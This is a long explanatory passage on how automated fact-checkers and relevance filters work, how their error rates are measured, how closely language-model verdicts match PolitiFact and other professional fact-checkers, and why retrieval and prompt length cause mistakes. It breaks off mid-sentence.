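# How far AI systems can be trusted to check facts and filter information

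## What do automated fact-checkers and relevance filters do?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a statement is true. Publishers check articles before they go out, and since the 2000s independent organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain have checked what politicians and others have already said in public. Automated fact-checking uses software for some or all of this work. The software takes a claim (a statement that evidence could show to be true or false) and returns a verdict, such as "true", "half true", "false" or "not enough information".

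A relevance filter is software that sorts documents, studies or posts into those that people will see and those that it sets aside. It does not check whether they are accurate, so it may show people a highly relevant article that is full of errors.

Both kinds of software exist because people cannot read or check everything. A typical fact-checking article about one claim takes roughly a day to research and write, according to *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017), which describes ClaimBuster, a system for finding claims worth checking. The 21 primary debates of the 2016 US presidential election alone contained 30,737 sentences.

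### One claim, step by step

In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump said he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact rated the claim false. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) uses the claim as its opening example and describes the steps that most automated systems follow.

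The system first has to pick the claim out of the debate. The usual test is check-worthiness, which is whether the general public would want to know if the statement is true. Guo and colleagues give the example of a claim about how many Americans had COVID-19 in a given month, which passes the test, unlike "water is wet". Some statements also fail because nobody could check them. No evidence is available for what time a stranger woke up this morning, and "cubist art is beautiful" is an opinion. Trump's sentence passes easily. It also has the surface features that ClaimBuster relied on most, a past-tense verb and a number. In ClaimBuster's data, 45% of the check-worthy sentences contained numbers, compared with 6% of the sentences with no factual claim.

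Whether a claim is worth checking is partly subjective, and the answer changes with time and audience. Guo and colleagues point out that the general public may see less need to check misinformation that harms a marginalised group than misinformation that targets the majority. A system that learns from journalists' past choices can also learn to overlook the kinds of claims they overlooked.

Many systems then look for an earlier fact-check of the same claim, since false claims come back in new wording. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a separate step in the sequence for CheckThat!, a yearly series of tasks on which research teams test fact-checking software. The search saves a lot of work, but only when the claim has been checked before.

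In evidence retrieval, the system searches for documents that bear on the claim. For the jobs claim, it needs employment figures under both administrations. PolitiFact found a gain of about 450,000 manufacturing jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession. A journalist would also assess the quality of each source, but most automated systems assume that a source such as Wikipedia, or the results of a search engine, can be trusted. In practice, "true" therefore means "agrees with the retrieved evidence", which is why Guo and colleagues often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

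The verdict can be a plain choice between two labels, but many claims do not fit one. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, give the example of George Osborne, then the British finance minister, who said that real household disposable income was rising. It had grown in the latest quarter with figures, and the last full calendar year was better than the one before. The most recent four quarters, though, were worse than the previous four. Channel 4's fact-checkers settled on half true. All the numbers were public and nobody disputed them, and the verdict still turned on which period to compare. (The Obama figure of 916,000 has the same feature, because it depends on when the count begins.)

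The last step is to explain the verdict. A list of links is a weak explanation because it doesn't show how the evidence led to the verdict. Guo and colleagues also distinguish plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to a reader, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the system reached its result. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. CheckThat! added writing a full article to its tasks only in 2026, and Struß and colleagues report from their own evaluations that articles by language models lag considerably behind those by experts. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes one team's entry, in which the model Llama 3.1 8B is given the professional fact-checker's verdict at the outset and so writes the case for a verdict it played no part in reaching. The task's rules allow this.

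### The same steps inside a chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot with web search about the jobs claim sees one reply, usually a few paragraphs with links. A single language model carries out the same steps to produce it. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes such a setup. The model splits a complex claim into sub-claims, in this case one about jobs under Trump and one about jobs under Obama and Biden. It searches for evidence on the sub-claims and summarises what it finds. It then uses the claim, the sub-claims and the summary to produce a justification and a verdict.

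The person who asks now chooses which claim to check, and the order of the remaining steps is less fixed. Older systems retrieve evidence once and then give a verdict based on whatever they found. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems in which the part that gives the verdict can trigger another search when its confidence is low.

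An ordinary search engine leaves more of the judgment to the reader. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, compared search engines, chatbots without web access, and AI Overviews, the summaries that a search engine's own AI writes in answer to a query. To score the search engines, they had to model a human reader. Their "lazy" reader goes down the list and accepts the first page that gives a definite yes or no, while their "diligent" reader takes the majority of the first three. An AI Overview needs no such model because the summary already contains the verdict.

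### One document through a relevance filter

A filter scores each of the millions of documents that might bear on the jobs claim, such as a newspaper article about factory employment. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple early method, used in the baseline system for its large collection of test claims. The system turns the claim and every document into lists of word counts, giving rare words more weight than common ones, and measures how similar each document's list is to the claim's. It keeps the most similar documents, then scores their sentences in the same way and keeps those that clear a cutoff the researchers tuned on a separate set of claims.

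This method gives a high score to an article that uses the claim's phrase "manufacturing jobs" and a low score to one that reports the same figures as "factory payrolls", because the second shares hardly any words with the claim. Many newer filters compare meanings instead of words, which helps with this problem, but they still keep or discard each document by comparing its score with a cutoff.

Relevance comes in degrees, so a single cutoff is a crude way to filter for it. The Chinese search data that Liu and colleagues used has four levels of relevance. A passage at the lowest level is unrelated to the query, one at the second is on topic but doesn't help, one at the third gives part of the answer, and one at the highest contains the answer. A filter with one cutoff has to place it somewhere on that scale.

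People choose the cutoff a relevance filter uses. ClaimBuster, which filters sentences, scores each one between 0 and 1, and its website had a slider that let users set the minimum score for highlighting a sentence. At a cutoff of 0.5, it picked out 776 sentences by Republican candidates in the 2016 primary debates and 484 by Democrats, about 5% and 7% of what each side said. The sentences that CNN's fact-checkers chose to check in those debates had an average score of 0.433, well above the 0.258 average of those they passed over but still below the cutoff. A lower cutoff would have included more of CNN's choices but given journalists more sentences to read.

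Automated fact-checkers filter for relevance twice, once when choosing which claims to check and once when choosing which evidence to use. They never give a verdict on a claim that falls below the cutoff, and they reach their verdicts without using documents that fall below it.

### How to count the errors

A made-up example of 10,000 posts, 2% of them false, is enough to define the usual measures. A checker correctly classifies about 90% of the false posts and about 90% of the true ones, and it flags every post it classifies as false.

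| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| True posts | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

- A false positive is an item that the system flagged or kept and should not have. There are 980 of them, all true posts.
- A false negative is an item that the system missed or discarded and should have flagged or kept. There are 20.
- Recall is the share of all the false posts that the checker found: 180 of 200, or 90%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity.
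- Precision is the share of the flags that are correct: 180 of 1,160, or about 16%.
- Prevalence is the share of false posts in the whole collection before any checking, here 2%.

If 200 of 10,000 posts are false, a checker that is right nine times out of ten will flag 180 false posts and 980 true ones. More than five of every six flags will be wrong because true posts greatly outnumber false ones. If half of the posts were false, the same checker would flag 4,500 false posts and 500 true ones, and 90% of its flags would be correct. Test sets often contain a far larger share of false claims than ordinary life does. In FEVER's test set, a third of the claims are false.

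The table also works for a relevance filter if "relevant" replaces "false" and "kept" replaces "flagged". Relevance filters are often also measured by their elusion rate, the share of discarded items that were relevant. Here it is 20 of 8,840, or about 0.2%, even though the filter discarded a tenth of all the relevant items.

ClaimBuster's precision fell when it was used on tweets instead of debates. In debate transcripts, where about 24% of sentences were check-worthy, it had 72% precision and 67% recall, and its 25 highest-scoring sentences were all check-worthy. Hassan and colleagues then ran it on 1,000 political tweets, of which only 39 were check-worthy. Of the 25 highest-scoring tweets, 12 were check-worthy, and a journalist would have had to read the top 100 to find 19 of the 39. The drop was partly due to the lower share of check-worthy tweets and partly to the system having been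 trained on debates, but these figures do not separate the two effects.

Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the system gets right, hides the problem. In the made-up example it is 90%. A checker that never flagged anything would score 98% and be useless. Researchers therefore often report macro F1, which starts from an F1 score for each label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

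This gives 0.26 for the label "false" and 0.95 for "true". Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.61, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. The checker that never flags anything gets 0.49. Usmanova and colleagues note that accuracy and macro F1 for the same model can differ by up to 20 points when the labels are very uneven.

None of these measures settles how to treat abstention, when a system declines to answer. Liu and colleagues tested nine systems on about 12,000 yes-or-no questions from real search logs between January and March 2026. They scored the systems against answers that an AI model had drawn from passages human annotators had marked as containing the answer. When the chatbot Qwen-Max gave a definite answer, it was right 78.9% of the time, the best result of the nine. But it gave a definite answer to only 42.7% of the questions, so it was right on about 34%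 of all the questions, the worst result.

### Early history

In 2014 Vlachos and Riedel defined fact-checking as a task for language software. They proposed that a system should extract a statement, turn it into questions, find the answers in suitable sources and use them to reach a verdict. Their dataset contained only 106 of the 221 statements they looked at from Channel 4 and PolitiFact. They left out, among others, statements about causes and about the future. Work on ClaimBuster began in December 2014. Its builders paid students, professors and journalists to label sentences from past presidential debates over about 20 months. During the 2016 election, the system scored the candidates' sentences live from television captions.

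FEVER (2018) supplied a much larger dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by taking facts from Wikipedia and often altering them, and other annotators then labelled them "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The baseline system labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence. Thorne and colleagues found that picking out the evidence sentences was the hardest part. These scores are now only of historical interest. *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (2019), with a BBC employee among its authors, presented a platform that retrieves evidence for a claim and predicts whether each piece supports or refutes it. Language models have since replaced most of the earlier components, but the sequence of claim, evidence and verdict still guides research, as *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking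 Effectiveness* (2026) notes.

### Where people meet these systems now

People probably encounter automated fact-checks most often in search engines, where they can get them without asking. When Liu and colleagues entered their 12,165 questions, Baidu returned a usable AI Overview for all but 40 and Bing for all but 6. Sogou, a third search engine in China, did so for about 70%. People also ask chatbots about claims directly, and on the social network X they can ask the chatbot Grok about a post in its replies. Social networks also use filters to choose which posts a user sees and which go to a human moderator or fact-checker.

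Fact-checking newsrooms mostly use software for the early steps. It monitors broadcasts and posts, suggests claims to check, and searches for matches among existing fact-checks. Full Fact has worked on a tool of this kind. Journalists usually decide the verdict themselves.

Medicine and law use relevance filters without fact-checking. Researchers writing a systematic review, which summarizes all the studies on a medical question, may start with thousands of abstracts, of which only a few dozen belong in the review. Software can rank the abstracts by likely relevance or discard the least likely ones. Lawyers in a large lawsuit face the same task with emails and contracts, some of which they must hand over to the other side.

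## How often do AI verdicts match those of professional fact-checkers?

Researchers usually test an automated fact-checker on claims that professionals have already checked, and count its verdict as correct when it matches theirs. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests of this kind in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, which appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in the Findings of ACL 2026, a conference volume on language technology, in July 2026.

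The researchers tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims from PolitiFact's archive, dating from its start in 2007 to October 2024. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind the current ones.

Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then either picked one of PolitiFact's six labels (true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or "pants on fire") or abstained by answering "not enough information". PolitiFact keeps "pants on fire" for claims that are ridiculous as well as false. It gave that label to the claim that a video showed Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic", but gave plain "false" to the claim that all McDonald's fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland.

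DeVerna and colleagues tested the models alone, with web search where a model offered it, and with curated context. For the curated context, they searched their database for the summaries of PolitiFact's own articles that were most similar to the claim. The table gives macro F1 for some of the models, with six summaries per claim in the curated-context test.

| Model | Alone | Web search | Curated context | Search and curated context |
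|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

### Models without search

The standard models, working alone, had macro F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.32. Picking one of the six labels at random would score about 0.16 on these claims. GPT-4o was right on 27% of the claims, while always answering "false" would be right on 31%, because PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims false. Always answering "false" would still have a very low macro F1.

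These accuracy figures count an abstention as a miss. Other researchers leave abstentions out, which makes their results look much better. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73% on the claims it classified, but it declined to classify 43% of them all, so it was right on about 42% of the whole set. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was 63% accurate, but it declined just 10% and was right on about 56% of the whole set.

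Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did slightly better in DeVerna and colleagues' test. The paper reports an average gain of 0.06, but that covers only the three models that improved on the standard model from the same company. Of these, o1 gained 0.12, DeepSeek-R1 0.06 and o3-mini 0.01. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 0.03, which lowers the average gain across all four to 0.04. A small gain would be expected if the models mostly lacked facts, since longer reasoning can't supply a missing figure such as the number of jobs a state lost.

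### Web search and the sources it found

Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but didn't help Google's. GPT-4o gained 0.50 and GPT-4o mini about 0.35, while both Gemini models scored slightly lower with search. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking included none. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that the Gemini models had trouble retrieving anything useful. If so, their scores are weak evidence of how well they would do with good search results.

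GPT-4o with search gave at least one link in 64% of its answers. In 46% it linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was checking, and GPT-4o mini did so in 44%. When GPT-4o also had curated context, it linked to that article in 59% of its answers. At least part of the gain from search therefore came from finding the published verdict.

Researchers can keep a model from finding PolitiFact's verdicts by removing the site's pages from the search results. Quelle and Bovet (2023) did so in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, an earlier test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each label. According to DeVerna and colleagues, accuracy on the six-label scale was low and uneven, from 0 to 86%, even with Google search. Both models are too old to show how a current one would perform with those pages removed.

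The OpenAI models cited fact-checking sites most often, then news outlets and government websites. PolitiFact was the most cited source, and other common ones included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN. Nearly 99% of the citations went to sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers generally credible, according to Stanford's summary of the research, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

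The sources also leaned to the left. DeVerna and colleagues measured this on a scale from −1, for websites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to +1, for those that only Republicans shared. The most common score was around −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own. The lean remained when they left out PolitiFact, and also when they replaced NewsGuard's ratings with another set. They suggest that the models or their search tools may favour left-leaning sources, or that the lean may come from the information available, for example if accurate sources tend to have more left-leaning audiences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The scale also measures who shares a website, not whether its content is slanted.

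### What the curated context contained

With curated context, all but the two smallest Llama models scored 0.80 or higher. DeVerna and colleagues report an average improvement of 233%, which is so large in large part because the starting scores were low. They conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it.

In this experiment, though, the database held a summary of PolitiFact's article on nearly every test claim, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The search usually ranked the matching summary first, and placed it in the top three for 96% of the claims and the top six for 98%. A model could score well by recognising the claim and copying the verdict. The result therefore shows that models can match a claim to a known verdict, but not that they can check a new claim.

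Matching is still useful for repeated claims, but the test made it easier than it is in practice. The researchers searched the database using PolitiFact's own wording of each claim, whereas repeated claims are usually worded differently. Even so, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, could not reliably copy the verdict, scoring only 0.38 when given six summaries.

When the search returned six summaries, it missed the right one for about 2% of the claims, or roughly 120. These cases are the closest to checking a new claim, since the models had other PolitiFact articles to read but not the one that settled the question. The models were instructed to answer "not enough information" when the summaries were irrelevant, but they often gave a verdict anyway. Most of the times they did abstain, they had the right summary.

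A stronger test would remove the verdicts from the summaries, or give the models only evidence that existed before PolitiFact published its article. DeVerna and colleagues tried neither, and they warn that models may do worse on breaking news. When someone asks X's chatbot Grok about a post from the last hour, often no professional has checked the claim yet.

### How far professionals agree with one another

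A model that disagrees with PolitiFact may still be right, since another professional fact-checker might disagree too. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which rates false claims from one to four "Pinocchios". Of 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Post, only 77 covered the same statements. According to an archived encyclopedia article on fact-checking, the two organisations gave 49 of these statements the same rating and another 22 a close one. That is 64% exact agreement, or 92% with the close ratings included. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements between "half true" and "mostly false".

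Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, made a larger comparison, between PolitiFact and Snopes from 2016 to August 2022. They used software to find 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The ratings were the same for 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why they differed:

| Reason for the different rating | Claims |
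|---|---|
| Snopes has extra labels, such as "satire" and "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The two focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One checked earlier, when the evidence was weaker | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The single contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact concerned a column in which Ben Carson, a Republican politician, wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and face deportation. Both checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact pointed out that the word could cover any American and rated it mostly false.

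Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree to a high degree. This is fair if it means that they don't contradict each other, but some of the differences the researchers set aside are differences in judgment. For example, both organisations found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but Snopes rated the claim false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. An AI that answered "false" would have been scored as correct against Snopes and wrong against PolitiFact. Excluding 57 pairs that turned out to be different claims, the organisations differed over focus, timing or interpretation in 73 of the remaining 692 pairs, about one in ten.

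The matching software adds some uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues tried it on Lim's data, only 75% of its matches were correct. They read the pairs with different ratings but not the 521 with the same rating, so some of those 521 may also be pairs of different claims that both happened to be false. Snopes and PolitiFact also don't always work independently. In April 2021 Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it false in an article that cited Snopes.

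*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in statements that Donald Trump made as president. The Washington Post and PolitiFact agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was deceptive at all. The near-complete agreement was partly due to how the statements were selected, because the Post's database held only false or misleading statements and the researchers left out those that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true.

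Fact-checkers can also differ more on broad political questions. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work by Marietta and colleagues, in which three American fact-checkers agreed on whether climate change exists but not on the consequences of the national debt.

The professionals' figures give a rough yardstick for the models:

| Compared with PolitiFact | Same label |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, alone | 27% |
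| o1, alone | 42% |
| The Washington Post's Fact Checker (Lim) | 64% |
| Snopes (Lee and colleagues) | 70% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 77% |
| GPT-4o with web search and curated context | 92% |

The claims and scales differ from row to row, so only the large gaps are informative. Models working alone agreed with PolitiFact far less often than other professionals do. GPT-4o with curated context agreed with PolitiFact far more often than the Post did, probably because it could read PolitiFact's verdict. Even a checker as good as the Post would probably differ from PolitiFact more often than this if it worked independently.

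### Agreement by chance

Two checkers will sometimes give the same label by luck, and this happens more often when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In a made-up example, checkers A and B rate the same 100 claims, and each rates 90 false and 10 true.

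| | B: false | B: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| A: true | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 claims, calling 84 false and 4 true. If they had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said "false" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the claims and "true" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each checker had rated half of the claims false, chance agreement would be 50%, and 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

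This matters for fact-checking because fact-checkers mostly write about claims they doubt. In Lee and colleagues' data, PolitiFact rated a claim true or mostly true in only 11% of its articles, while Snopes did so in 29%. The agreement percentages in that study are not corrected for chance.

Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 in an early version of her paper. In the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), she describes this as much lower than social scientists accept when two people code the same data. Other comparisons have produced lower values. The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, cites a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which three fact-checkers rated 207 articles and all agreed on 49.3% of them. Their Fleiss kappa, a similar measure for three or more raters, was 0.38. Some of the disagreement may come from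 rating whole articles, which usually contain many claims.

DeVerna and colleagues published per-label results for their best and worst performers, which is enough to estimate kappa. It is about 0.05 for Llama 3.2 3B on its own, hardly better than chance. For GPT-4o with search and curated context, it is about 0.90, again far above the 0.52 between the Post and PolitiFact.

### Why six labels give lower scores than two

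A model choosing among six labels can make more kinds of error than one with fewer labels, and most scoring methods treat all errors as equally serious. If the fact-checker's verdict is "false", macro F1 and the basic form of kappa penalise a model as heavily for answering "mostly false" as for answering "true".

Suppose a model rates every claim one step too harshly on a six-label scale, calling true claims mostly true, half-true claims mostly false, and so on. It gets only the "pants on fire" claims right, because there is no harsher label. If the six labels are equally common, its accuracy is one in six, or 17%. If the top three labels are then grouped as "true" and the bottom three as "false", only the half-true claims are misclassified, and the accuracy of the same answers rises to 83%.

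Real results show the same effect. In 2023 work by Hoes and colleagues, cited by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims when it chose between two labels. With six labels, its accuracy ranged from 10% on claims rated true to 47% on those rated mostly true.

Some of the distinctions are also hard to draw from evidence. The facts about Oreos and French fries don't show which false claim is ridiculous enough to be rated "pants on fire". GPT-4o with search and curated context correctly labelled 98% of the false claims but only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims, and it probably labelled most of the rest false. The search also retrieved the right summary less often for "pants on fire" claims, so the difficulty of judging what is ridiculous was not the only cause of the gap.

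Grouping the labels can make agreement look worse. An early version of Lim's study reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings from the Post and PolitiFact. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, checked the data and found no statement that one organisation called true and the other called false. Lim had split each scale in half, and many ratings lay close to the split. In four cases, she counted PolitiFact's "mostly false" and the Post's two Pinocchios as opposites. Editors at both organisations objected to how she had matched their scales, and Glenn Kessler of the Post described the line between two and three Pinocchios as fuzzy.

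Two-label scores are useful to a reader who only wants to know whether to believe a post. They are less informative about claims in the middle of the scale, where professionals disagree most and politicians often choose ambiguous wording. Critics dispute whether such claims should get a one-word verdict.

### Tests of newer models

No published test of 2026 models appears comparable with the one by DeVerna and colleagues. The closest tests use different labels, claims or scoring.

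*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a side check of two OpenAI models against PolitiFact's verdicts. The models scored how misleading each claim was. The larger model, GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version), gave average scores of 0.37 to true claims, 0.55 to mostly true, 0.77 to mostly false and 0.90 to false ones. These averages follow the order of PolitiFact's verdicts, but the scores of individual claims can be far from the average.

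For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the researchers counted every claim that scored above 0.86 as false. This gave a macro F1 of 0.698 for separating true claims from false ones. A program that called everything false would score 0.49 on the same claims, since 1,758 were false and only 67 true. The result is hard to compare with the 0.26 of GPT-4o alone, because it covers only the two ends of the scale. The researchers also chose the cutoff after looking at scores for claims from the same collection, which tends to inflate results.

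Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, built a larger collection of 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages, many with pictures or videos. They tested recent models on it, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores run from −1, for a claim that is false or misleading, to +1, for one that holds up, and the error is the squared distance between the model's score and the reference score. If the reference is +1, a cautious 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 and a confident −1 gives an error of 4. Near misses therefore add little to the error, which avoids much of the problem with six labels. They report substantial room for improvement.

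The reference scores in VeriTaS come only indirectly from professional fact-checkers. Four language models read the fact-checkers' articles and converted each verdict to the new scale. The researchers discarded claims on which the four models differed widely, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. Only about 0.3% of the original fact-checks concerned accurate claims, so language models also wrote corrected versions of false claims to balance the collection.

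Rothermel and colleagues add new claims every quarter because models may have read the older fact-checks in training. They found that models did worse on claims published after their training data ended. The PolitiFact claims in DeVerna and colleagues' test end in October 2024, so a model from 2026 might score higher on them simply because it had seen more of the verdicts.

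## Why do AI fact-checkers get claims wrong?

A model may be able to repeat a published verdict on a claim if that verdict was in its training data. For other claims, it has to find evidence, interpret it correctly and assess whether it is strong enough for a verdict. It can fail at any of these steps, and sometimes the evidence is out of date or nobody has published any yet.

Some of the errors that researchers count against a model are due to reference answers (the human verdicts or labels used for scoring) that are wrong or debatable. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, separately review a sample of 40 errors by fact-checking systems. In these reviews, 38% of the errors were attributed to a wrong reference answer or to a point that the labelling guidelines left open. This figure is rough because the two models agreed only moderately (kappa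 of 0.55). Usmanova and colleagues treat differences of less than about five points between systems as noise.

### Poor evidence can be worse than none

In the main part of their August 2026 study, Usmanova and colleagues compared nine systems on four collections of claims. The simplest picked labels at random. The two most elaborate, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, had come first and second in a 2025 fact-checking competition. The language models in this part, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, are small and date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot is right.

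In the table, "best recall" is the share of the relevant documents that the best search method put among its first five results. (AVeriTeC uses a looser test of relevance than the others.)

| Collection | Claims | Documents to search | Best recall | Macro F1 of SANCTUARY | Macro F1 of random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Biomedical claims written by experts | 5,183 research abstracts | 73% | 0.70 | 0.33 |
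| AVeriTeC | Claims from fact-checking websites | 32,818 web pages | 13% | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| ClimateFEVER | Real-world claims about climate | 5,240 Wikipedia pages | 24% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| ClimateCheck | Social media posts about climate | 394,269 research abstracts | 12% | 0.31 | 0.33 |

SANCTUARY had the best SciFact score of the nine systems but did slightly worse than random labels on ClimateCheck. A newsroom that chose it for its SciFact score would have had no warning of this.

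ClimateCheck is hard to search partly because it has so many abstracts, and partly because people on social media don't write like scientists. The researchers paraphrase one post as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis". The post shares no words with the abstract that supports it, and the search returned an unrelated abstract about sea-surface temperature.

Evidence on the right topic can also mislead. The reference answer for one AVeriTeC claim, that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%, is "supported". The system found a web page that gave 70%, a figure from a different group in the trial, and labeled the claim false.

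When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the search results with evidence that human annotators had selected, the accuracy of the two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. They conclude that the search causes more errors than the model's reasoning does. DeVerna and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from their test with curated context, although the evidence in that test included the verdict.

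The scores without any evidence complicate this conclusion. On ClimateCheck, Llama 3.1 70B was right about 54% of the time when it saw only the claim, and 35% when it also had search results. In another experiment, hand-picked abstracts added 15 points. That gain would bring the model to roughly 50%, still no better than with the claim alone, though this is an estimate because the two experiments used different search methods. The model seems to have had trouble using the right abstracts as well as finding them. Some of its success without evidence may come from clues in the claims' wording, since a simple program that learned only from their words reached 60%.

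Usmanova and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. They kept the model and the instructions the same and changed only the evidence:

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct on AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Correct on ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 69% |
| Results of a word-count search | 38% | 60% |
| The same, with a second search if the model asked for it | 48% | 56% |
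| Evidence chosen by annotators | 87% | 71% |

On AVeriTeC, the search results cut the number of correct verdicts from 51 to 24. The drop on ClimateCheck was only five claims, which could easily be due to chance.

The AVeriTeC result probably overstates how badly poor evidence misleads a current chatbot. The search simply counted shared words and supplied only three passages per claim. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did far better with a real web search than without one. AVeriTeC's claims also come from fact-checking websites, so the model's 81% without evidence may partly reflect verdicts it remembered. In addition, the Llama models were instructed to answer "not enough" when the supplied evidence was insufficient. If Opus had similar instructions, it was following them when it gave that answer to three useless passages, but it was marked wrong whenever the reference answer was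 "supported" or "refuted".

A second search is of limited use if the model doesn't notice how poor its evidence is. After the first search, 39 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims had the wrong verdict, but Opus asked for more evidence on only 16.

Chatbots that search the live web also find sources that no researcher would put in a test collection. In 2026 Full Fact asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles of a kind Full Fact regularly debunks. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, found that 35% of answers to foreign policy questions cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots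 struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Citing RT doesn't make an answer wrong, and RT may be the right source for a question about the Russian government's position. But a model that treats every search result as equally reliable will repeat whatever it finds, including material planted for it to find.

### Right evidence, wrong verdict

A model can have the right evidence in its prompt and still make little use of it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, from February 2026, tests how this depends on the length of the prompt and the position of the evidence. The researchers gave five open models claims from three collections, along with the evidence needed to judge each claim. They hid the evidence in irrelevant text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. The prompts ranged from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words), or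 very roughly 1,500 to 12,000 words, and the evidence appeared at one of 11 positions from beginning to end.

The models generally did best when the evidence was at the beginning or the end, and worse when it was somewhere between. Accuracy also tended to fall as the prompts got longer. For Llama 3.1 70B, which had to choose between "supported" and "refuted", the effect was large:

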